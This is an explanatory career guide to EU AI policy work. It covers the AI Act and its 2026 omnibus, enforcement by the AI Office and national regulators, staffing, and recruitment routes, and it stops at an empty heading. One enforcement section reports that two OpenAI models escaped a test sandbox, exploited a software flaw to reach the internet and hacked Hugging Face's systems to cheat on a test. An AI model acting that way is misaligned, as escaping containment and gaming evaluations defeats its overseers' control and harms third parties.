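# Brussels or a national capital: where to build a career in EU AI policy

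## What is the choice, and who writes the EU's rules on AI?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. It sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which have sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or medical devices. It also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and many other products. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a second law, the AI omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Someone who wants to influence EU AI policy can work in Brussels, where the EU's main institutions sit, or in a member state, whose government negotiates EU laws and then does much of the work of applying them.

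In Brussels, the typical jobs are in the Commission, the EU's executive, and in the European Parliament. A Commission policy officer drafts laws and guidance and defends them in negotiations. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and coordinates the AI Act. A specialist there may be a lawyer or an engineer, and might spend the week on a model evaluation or a code of practice. An adviser to a member of the Parliament reads the drafts, writes amendments and negotiates wording with other members' offices.

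In a national capital, a ministry official prepares the country's position on EU laws and later works out how to apply them at home. An adviser in the national parliament watches what the government agrees to in Brussels. A regulator works for a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on its country's market and can order corrections or impose fines. Each member state also has a delegation in Brussels, its Permanent Representation, whose staff live there but work for their national government.

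### How a draft becomes law

EU laws on AI go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, then the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, amend it until they agree on one version. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's summary of the omnibus proposal, describes the Parliament as acting "on an equal footing with the Council". The omnibus is a convenient example of the procedure because it took just over seven months and the working papers show how the text changed.

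EU rules on AI start in the Commission, where policy officers and their heads of unit write the draft, the commissioners' political staff steer it, and the commissioners adopt it together. On 19 November 2025 the commissioners proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late and some member states were late in naming their authorities. Under the proposal, the rules would start six months after the Commission decided that standards or other aids to compliance were ready, or twelve months after for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. If no decision came, the rules would still apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

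Pressure for such a proposal had built up before the Commission drafted it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, the Polish government made simpler digital rules a priority when it chaired the Council in 2025, and in October of that year the heads of state and government asked the Commission for "further ambitious simplification packages". In the Commission's consultation, several business representatives asked for a new timeline for the high-risk rules. NGOs and citizens saw no need for one, and small companies asked for guidance and tools rather than changes to the law. The national leaders had asked for simplification in general, which did not amount to ordering the delay, but the Commission's officials could expect a friendly reception for it.

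In the Council, a proposal goes first to a working group. Each member state sends officials from its ministry at home or its Permanent Representation. The country that holds the Council's Presidency, which rotates every six months, chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts. The omnibus went to the Antici Group on Simplification. Before the group met on 15 December 2025, the Danish Presidency circulated a discussion note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), asking delegates which delay they preferred. They could support the Commission's mechanism, support it with a stronger role for member states, choose a timeline that did not depend on support measures, or suggest something else. The Presidency said it was hurrying because the Commission, the member states and European companies wanted it to.

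Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026 and wrote the first compromise. It deleted the Commission's trigger and turned the two latest possible dates into fixed ones, "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market", according to the explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). Under the Commission's version, the rules could have started before December 2027 if the standards had arrived early, whereas fixed dates guarantee the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reports in *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* that the Cypriots worked from member states' feedback, though the Presidency's notes do not name the governments that wanted fixed dates.

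On other points, the national officials made the law stricter than the Commission had wanted. For example, companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk would still have to register it, although the Commission had proposed dropping this duty for some systems. After the member states sent written comments, Stieffatre described the Council's emerging version as "stricter and more politically secure" in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Cyprus's second compromise also gave national authorities more say in AI Office decisions that affect their markets. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) explains that compromise article by article. A third text followed for a meeting on 9 March.

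A national official in such a group does the work of an EU lawmaker without the title. The official represents a government and follows instructions, but those instructions come from colleagues in the ministry, often the few people who know the file well. The wording the group agrees on can later bind companies and authorities in 27 countries. Officials from small countries can have this influence too. Cyprus has about a million inhabitants, and its officials wrote the Council's text on AI during its six-month Presidency. Ireland holds the Presidency until the end of 2026, and Lithuania and Greece follow in 2027.

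The member states' ambassadors to the EU sit above the working groups and meet in a committee called Coreper. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reports that they adopted the Council's negotiating position on 13 March 2026. When the law was ready for adoption in June, the Council's secretariat suggested in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulations* (2026) that it go to ministers as an "A" item, to be approved without debate. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

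One urgent law on which most governments agreed cannot show how the Council usually works. The estimate that political scientists repeat most often, from the 1990s, is that working groups settle about 70 per cent of the Council's business. Later researchers who counted only legislation found ministers more involved than that figure suggests. Ministers can also shape a text without discussing it at a Council meeting, through the instructions their officials carry. But a ministry official who never meets a minister from another country may still influence the wording a good deal.

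Advisers in national parliaments have a smaller role, which varies by country. Austria's parliament receives the Council's working papers, including those with restricted circulation. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII* (2025) lists a paper dated 15 December 2025 as received the next day, early enough for an adviser to raise a problem while the government is still forming its view. Parliamentary committees in Austria and Denmark can bind a minister's negotiating position, but in many other countries they can only question the government and offer opinions.

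While the Council works on its version, the Parliament writes its own. A committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who drafts amendments and negotiates them with the other political groups. The members' advisers and the committee's staff do much of the writing. Two committees shared the omnibus, so it had two rapporteurs: Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe. On 18 March the committees adopted their report, which set the same fixed dates as the Council's version, by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament then backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to the vote record in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

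The members of the Parliament influenced other parts of the law. They wanted to give companies three months instead of six to start marking AI-generated content, and the final law gives them three. They also wanted lighter duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Several business organisations had argued in a joint statement on 12 March that those laws, not the AI Act, should cover AI in such products.

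The last stage is a set of three-way negotiations, or trilogues. The Presidency speaks for the Council and the rapporteurs for the Parliament, while the Commission mediates and often supplies wording. Both sides had the same dates for the postponement, so they argued mainly about industrial products. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that one round of talks collapsed over machinery and medical devices. In early May the negotiators reached a compromise, set out in a Council press release that the EEAS republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. Under the compromise, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission may add AI safety requirements under the machinery rules instead. For sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the EU can limit the AI Act's application where the sector's own law has similar requirements.

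The omnibus had less support in the Parliament's final vote in June than in its first. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records the final vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. According to the dates in McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

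It is harder to say what lobbyists achieved. CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that became law. But those dates came from the Commission's draft, and the Danish Presidency had put a fixed timeline on its list of options by December. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait for the standards and did not get its way. The papers do show that Commission officials decided there would be a delay and how long it could last, and that national officials removed the condition. Someone who wants to decide whether a law is reopened should probably work in the Commission, or close to the leaders who press it to act, but there is a chance to influence particular articles from either Brussels or a national capital.

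### The dispute of 2023 over general-purpose models

Officials lose control of a text when large governments decide that it matters politically. This happened to the AI Act near the end of its negotiation. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 came before ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. In June 2023, the Parliament amended its position to include binding duties for developers of such models. In November, with the trilogues nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such binding rules.

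The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the models underneath. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were then building such models, and supporters of the paper feared that heavy rules would hold them back against American rivals. Critics answered that companies that build AI into their products cannot fix a flaw in a model someone else trained, so rules for uses alone would put the burden on the wrong firms.

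The paper mattered because of how the Council votes. A law like the AI Act needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent of the population can block it. France, Germany and Italy have well over 40 per cent between them, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The three governments lost on the main point. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model and inform the companies that build on it, though the Act exempts many open-source developers from these two duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, keep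 them secure, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can fine providers that break these rules.

Part of the three governments' approach survived. A provider can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with input from the companies. Nobody can say with confidence how much of this resulted from the joint paper and how much the negotiators would have written anyway. Self-reporting is still in dispute. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other NGOs complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The NGOs want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself.

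An anonymous practitioner's guide, *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), took France's resistance to the AI Act as a reason to seek promotion in an important national administration. This reasoning applies best to countries such as Germany and France, whose governments can come close to stopping a law. Estonian or Portuguese officials cannot count on that influence and depend more on persuasive drafting, allies and their country's turn holding the Council presidency.

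### What stays mainly national

Some of the most consequential decisions about AI do not go through this procedure. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Someone who wants to work on autonomous weapons, or on how intelligence services use AI, will find most of the posts in national defence and interior ministries. The EU funds some joint defence research, and governments coordinate their foreign policy in Brussels, but foreign policy decisions generally require unanimity, which gives each government a veto.

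Export controls on chip-making equipment are a narrower case with higher stakes. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, so whoever decides where those machines may go has some control over who can make the hardware for training large models. The EU has a common regulation and control list for goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities decide on each licence, and governments can add their own controls. The Netherlands did so in 2023, when it began to also require licences for some of ASML's older types of machine. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy* named the Dutch government's work on these restrictions as a job worth seeking. Commission officials can coordinate policy, but they do not decide on ASML's licences. This is a strong argument for a Dutch candidate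 to choose The Hague, but it does not apply to most other capitals.

National leaders also started the most ambitious European effort of 2026 on international rules. On 21 September, the Finnish president and prime minister and the prime minister of Norway, which is not an EU member, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described the goal as an international body to monitor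 AI safety, but the signatories asked states only to explore the idea.

Leaders of eight EU countries signed, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. France and Italy were not on the first list, but France signed a follow-up on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). In it, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better sharing of information about incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. Finland and the Netherlands were the only other EU members to sign, and no EU institution did. These are political promises that no court will enforce, but officials in foreign ministries and leaders' offices negotiated them without waiting for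 a Commission proposal.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in November that the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, as Uuk reported. A policy officer in the Commission can therefore work on AI diplomacy too. National governments are also building capacity for it. Finland's foreign minister announced a group of Finnish and international experts on what AI means for the country's foreign and security policy, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*.

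## Who enforces the AI Act, and with what staff?

The Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. Broadly, the Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise systems. A model is the trained core of a product, such as the one behind a chatbot, while a system is the finished product, such as the chatbot itself or a program that ranks job applicants. However, the omnibus moved supervision of some of the best-known systems to the Commission.

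### The legal division

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission may enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The Office's staff can demand documents from a provider (Article 91) and evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it (Article 92). The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It can impose a fine just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026.

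Article 70 requires each member state to appoint at least two kinds of authority to oversee AI systems. A notifying authority approves the testing bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Inspectors at a market surveillance authority can demand a company's documents, data sets and source code. Anyone can send this authority a complaint, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Article 99 sets the maximum fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

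The omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote Article 75 and gave the AI Office sole charge of some systems. The AI Office now supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

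The final text of the omnibus leaves national authorities in charge of some systems that run on their maker's own model. These are systems that belong to products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises the company that makes a system, not its ordinary customers, so a German employer that uses an American company's tool still answers to a German authority. National authorities therefore remain responsible for far more companies, while the AI Office supervises the chatbots and platforms with the most users.

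The AI Office's new powers over these systems also began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can make a company's promises legally binding and fine it for breaking them. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

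National officials can still contribute to these cases. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, or borrow that authority's experts. An inspector at a national regulator might therefore spend several months on a Brussels case.

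### The AI Board

Member states coordinate their enforcement in the European AI Board, which Article 65 set up. Each state sends one representative, often from the ministry in charge of digital policy. The AI Office and the EU's data protection supervisor attend as observers. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the Board's tasks as advice and coordination. The national market surveillance authorities also meet through the Board to exchange expertise.

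The Commission has to consult the Board before it evaluates a model, and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice is good enough. But the Board cannot overrule a national authority or order the Commission to open a case. The European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. The AI Board cannot, so two countries could treat similar tools differently for some time. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that national officials wanted stronger coordination at EU level but saw no quick solution.

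National officials who sit on the Board, or who brief someone who does, see the Commission's guidance early and have a chance to change it. They have much less influence over individual cases against companies such as OpenAI.

### A frontier model with a suspected systemic risk

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began less than two weeks later. If something similar happened now, the case would probably go as follows.

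The provider would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office under Article 55. If it did not, the office could still learn of the problem from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can send formal alerts, or from a company that builds products on the model. The office's staff would open a file and ask the provider for its test results and risk management plan.

If the documents did not settle the matter, the AI Office could consult the Board and then evaluate the model. Its engineers, or experts it appoints, would access the model through the provider's API or, if necessary, inspect its source code. This is the most technical job in the system, because evaluators have to decide which tests would reveal the danger and whether the provider's explanation fits the results.

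If an evaluation raised a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission could demand safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. In practice its officials would probably talk to the provider first, and they can accept binding commitments. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. National authorities don't vote on fines or the other measures, but the provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

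### A hiring tool sold in Germany

Suppose a company in Munich sells a program that sorts CVs, a use the European Commission gives as an example of high-risk AI. A rejected applicant complains, suspecting that the program marks down older candidates.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks, would open the case. The German government's draft *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes it the authority for all AI systems that the law does not assign to another body. Its staff would ask for the technical documentation and check how the company had tested for bias. They could order the company to correct the program or take it off the market, or they could fine the company. If the Munich company had built the program on another firm's model and could not explain how that model behaved, the Bundesnetzagentur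 could ask the AI Office to obtain the information.

If the Munich company also has customers in other countries, the Bundesnetzagentur would have to tell the Commission and the other member states about any restriction it imposed. If another country's authority objected within three months, the Commission would decide whether the German measure was justified (Articles 79 and 81). Brussels can therefore make the final decision in a case that German officials investigated.

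The complaint would go elsewhere if the facts were slightly different. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the employers that used the tool. The AI Office would also supervise a recruitment feature inside LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. If Bavaria's state government used the Munich program to hire its own staff, the draft law would put a Bavarian authority in charge.

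Most of this cannot happen yet, because the high-risk rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the Bundesnetzagentur could act if the program used a banned practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions in video interviews. Even then, the rules will not cover a private employer's tool that was on the market before that date, unless its maker significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so one of the first disputes may well be about which updates count as significant.

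### Staff in Brussels

A few dozen people at the AI Office work on the safety of the most powerful models. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, replying to a member of the Parliament, counted more than 140 people in the AI Office and more than 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The trade news site Forkast puts the total at roughly 165. The counts may differ because they were made at different times or because some include people on temporary arrangements.

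According to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030. They presumably meant the enforcement team, since the whole AI Office already has about that many people. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article compared the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million Britain initially gave its AI Security Institute. The British institute also tests models, but it has no law like the AI Act to enforce.

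The omnibus says the AI Office must have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget negotiations. The AI Office plans to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. They would help it take over supervision of the AI systems that Article 75 assigns to it and run a sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test new AI systems. The AI Office would become much larger, but some of the new staff will work on chatbots and online platforms, so the team that evaluates frontier models may not gain many people.

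With so few people, each specialist can have a lot of influence. An engineer who joins the safety unit may be one of a handful who understand a particular risk, and may write the questions that a large AI company has to answer. But the unit can probably investigate only a few models closely at once, and its managers may have to leave serious problems uninvestigated.

### The state of the national authorities

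Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's public list had a contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. But the list is a rough guide. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and put its Agency for Digital Government in charge, yet the Commission's list still had no contact point for Denmark in the spring. Three of the eight listed contact points were still awaiting final national approval.

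The Future of Life Institute found on 17 June 2026 that nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had a draft law or a partial arrangement, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither.

Germany now has a law too. Parliament had passed it by 12 June, according to ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). It took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced the same day that it was starting work immediately as the country's central AI supervisor.

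The German parliament's budget committee estimates in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts for its work under the AI Act. Of the specialist posts, 24 are in the senior grade of the civil service, which usually requires a master's degree. The agency would spend about €6.6 million a year on the posts and their overheads, and another €6.5 million on running costs such as IT and a sandbox.

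The estimate also includes posts at other federal bodies: 13 at the cybersecurity agency, eight at an agency that provides technology to the police and intelligence services, and five at the institute for occupational safety. The 16 federal states and their local authorities bear about two thirds of the €49 million yearly cost. German candidates therefore have reason to look beyond the Bundesnetzagentur.

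The committee thinks the agencies need these posts, but not all of them exist yet. It left the details to later budgets and expects ministries to find the money within their own spending plans. On 1 January 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff supervising both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, according to a government answer to the Bundestag. If it fills the new posts, it will have about as many AI Act specialists as the AI Office has in its safety unit.

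France and the Netherlands still had only draft laws in mid-June. The French government wants existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, coordinated by the DGCCRF, its consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate. Its plan also gives the CNIL, the data protection authority, a substantial role. The Dutch draft, published in April, involves ten authorities. The data protection authority (AP) and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) would coordinate them, and the RDI would be the contact point for other countries and the Commission.

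In such decentralised systems, AI jobs may be at a financial or medical regulator that few people associate with AI policy. Before applying in Paris or The Hague, a candidate should ask which agencies have money for AI posts, because a government can name an authority long before it pays for staff.

### When the national jobs gain real work

National authorities will take on their main tasks in stages. The dates below include those that the omnibus changed.

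| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market in August |
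| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Someone who joins a national authority in early 2027 will therefore spend most of the first year on preparation. Companies will want to know whether their products are high-risk, and the authority will need a complaints procedure and people who can read technical documentation. Notifying authorities will be busy before the main rules start, because many existing testing bodies have until January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. Preparatory work is less exciting than an investigation, but the people who write an authority's first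 procedures may influence how it works for years.

Specialists in medical devices or other products will have to wait longer. The AI Office, or a national authority already enforcing the bans and transparency rules, offers a better chance of investigating companies soon.

The enforcement record is bound to be short at both EU and national level. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, and the main high-risk rules do not apply yet. Since August 2025, countries with an enforcement authority have been able to punish banned practices, but Germany went almost a year without one.

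Cases against large technology companies also take time. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case the AI Office opened in August 2026 would end in the second half of 2028.

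## How do people get in, and how easily can they move?

The EU institutions hire through a few formal routes, and nearly all of them require EU citizenship and a working knowledge of two EU languages. National ministries and regulators follow their own countries' rules, so a graduate may have to take a competitive exam in Paris and an ordinary job interview in The Hague.

### The competition for permanent posts

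The European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) runs the competitions that lead to permanent EU posts. The general competition for graduates is called AD5, after the grade at which administrators start. Applications closed in March 2026, seven years after the previous round, and the tests began on 9 November, according to Euronews' *EPSO* (2026).

The entry requirements are low. EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2026) requires a degree of at least three years but no work experience. Candidates take all the tests online. They take reasoning tests in their first language, then multiple-choice tests on the EU and on digital skills and a 40-minute essay in their second. EPSO plans to mark the essays of only the roughly 2,200 candidates with the best multiple-choice results, and the essay counts for 15 per cent of the final score. None of the tests covers AI expertise, so a machine learning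 researcher has little advantage over other candidates.

EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026) puts the final count at 174,727 applicants for 1,490 places on the reserve list, the pool from which the institutions recruit. The odds of getting onto the list are 0.85 per cent, or one in 117, compared with 0.65 per cent in 2019, when 22,644 people competed for 147 places. Batista Cabanas and Heinz, in *EPSO exam*, had expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants this time and a success rate of about 3 per cent. Someone who takes every test has a better chance than 0.85 per cent, because many applicants never turn up. When EPSO tried out its new testing platform in January, 30 per cent of the people it had invited stayed away. If the same share were absent in November, the odds for those who took the tests would be about 1.2 per cent.

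Successful candidates go on a list that is valid for a year, and they still have to find a unit that wants them. Kiorri and Yilmaz, in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, estimate that about 750 people, or 0.43 per cent of applicants, will get permanent posts. András Baneth, an expert on the tests, expected about 1,200 job offers, or 0.69 per cent, according to POLITICO's *EU Commission’s hiring contest begins … 7 years after the last one*. Few of those jobs will be in AI policy.

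The starting pay of around €6,000 a month given in press reports is gross, but applicants can easily take it for net pay because some career guides call EU salaries tax-free. The pay table in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025) sets basic AD5 pay at €6,152.64 a month from July 2025. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, but the EU deducts its own tax, along with pension and health contributions. Most people who move to Belgium for the job also receive an expatriation allowance of 16 per cent, or almost €1,000 a month. A single person who receives the allowance probably takes home a little less than €6,000, and a Belgian in the same job nearly €1,000 less.

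Someone who has lived in Belgium during roughly the five years before joining an EU institution usually doesn't get the expatriation allowance, unless they were there to work for another state or an international organisation. Working at a Brussels think tank for a few years first can therefore cost someone the allowance, but working at a Permanent Representation should not.

### Contract posts at the AI Office

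For someone who wants to work on AI, a contract post is a more direct way in. In the summer of 2026, the AI Office invited applications for about 40 such posts, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, mainly in the office's compliance and safety units.

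The technology specialists can come from fields such as model evaluation, interpretability, security, chip infrastructure or forecasting, and the call sets no minimum years of experience for them. Lawyers need a master's degree and two years of relevant work, or a bachelor's degree and three years. That work must include hands-on compliance monitoring or investigations, for example at a national authority. A lawyer who spends 2027 and 2028 at the Bundesnetzagentur could meet this requirement for a later call.

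The contracts last a year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. Basic pay in the graduate-level group starts at €4,449 a month and exceeds €8,000 in the top grade; paralegals start at €3,476 at least. Candidates had to register in EPSO's database and send the AI Office a form by 8 September. When a post comes up, the AI Office looks for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Some applicants could wait more than a year to hear anything. The number of applicants isn't public, so the odds are unknown.

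Contract agents can try for a permanent post through the Commission's internal competitions, generally after three years of service. The 2026 internal AD5 competition had 100 places on its list, according to the coaching firm EU Training (2026). The field of candidates is much smaller than in the open competition.

### Why the AI Office struggled to hire

In June 2024, the AI Office had 60 people and planned to grow to 140 by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). It had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, and both posts were still empty in autumn 2025. Its first calls for applications opened in March 2024, and recruitment from them was still under way that December, when the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) announced the next ones.

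Transformer found several reasons. The AI Office offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, which is good pay for a public body, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excluded most of the world's specialists, and many of the Europeans with the right skills had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris. At least two people left the AI Office in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles and pay them more than normal civil service rates.

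Even so, the safety unit attracted some strong people. Its first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research institute RAND, and others came from Google and the British institute. The AI Office now has more than 140 staff, which meets its original target. It has also advertised for an assistant who may help organise recruitment for its new enforcement work (European Commission, 2026). But the pay scales and the citizenship rule have not changed, and an engineer with an offer from an AI company may not want to wait for a one-year contract that depends on next year's budget. The AI Office can probably fill its legal and operational posts, but it will likely still struggle to find people who can test frontier models.

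### Traineeships, parliamentary assistants and funded placements

The Commission's Blue Book traineeship is open to graduates in any subject. It lasts five months and starts every March and October. The most detailed guide to it is *EAs interested in EU policy*, which a Commission employee wrote in January 2023 for people in the effective altruism movement. Between 2019 and 2022, an average of 839 out of 11,215 applicants got a place, or 7.5 per cent. The grant was about €1,300 a month when the guide appeared. It is normally a quarter of basic AD5 pay, which would now be about €1,540.

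Most trainees want to stay, but informal estimates in the guide suggest that between 5 and 20 per cent do stay. A few enter the Junior Professional Programme, which took 25 of about 1,000 applicants. The others need a temporary contract, and according to the guide, units fill most of these posts without advertising them. It therefore helps to do the traineeship in a unit with money to hire, and to meet people in other units early. Some work experience before the traineeship also improves the chance of a job afterwards. Nobody can do more than one long traineeship across the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, so the choice of traineeship matters.

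Members of the European Parliament usually have two or three accredited assistants. Members choose their own assistants, who don't have to pass a competition, and decide their grade, so basic pay ranges from €2,377 to €10,949 a month. Being in the member's party often helps, though many members also hire outsiders. An assistant's influence depends heavily on the member's committee work. Assistants to Arba Kokalari or Michael McNamara in early 2026 would have been close to the omnibus negotiations, while most other members' assistants had little to do with AI. The contract ends when the member leaves the Parliament, and the next election is in 2029.

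The Talos Fellowship trains about 50 people a year in AI governance, with an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels. Its strongest fellows then get a paid six-month placement, often at a think tank or NGO. A placement costs the programme about €20,000, or some €3,300 a month, though the fellow may not receive all of that. By the organisers' count, 58 of the 83 people who completed the programme between 2022 and 2025 went on to work on advanced AI policy and safety, though the programme selects people who were already likely to find such jobs. Most of its money has come from one American funder, which makes some government bodies reluctant to take its fellows.

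### How much nationality matters

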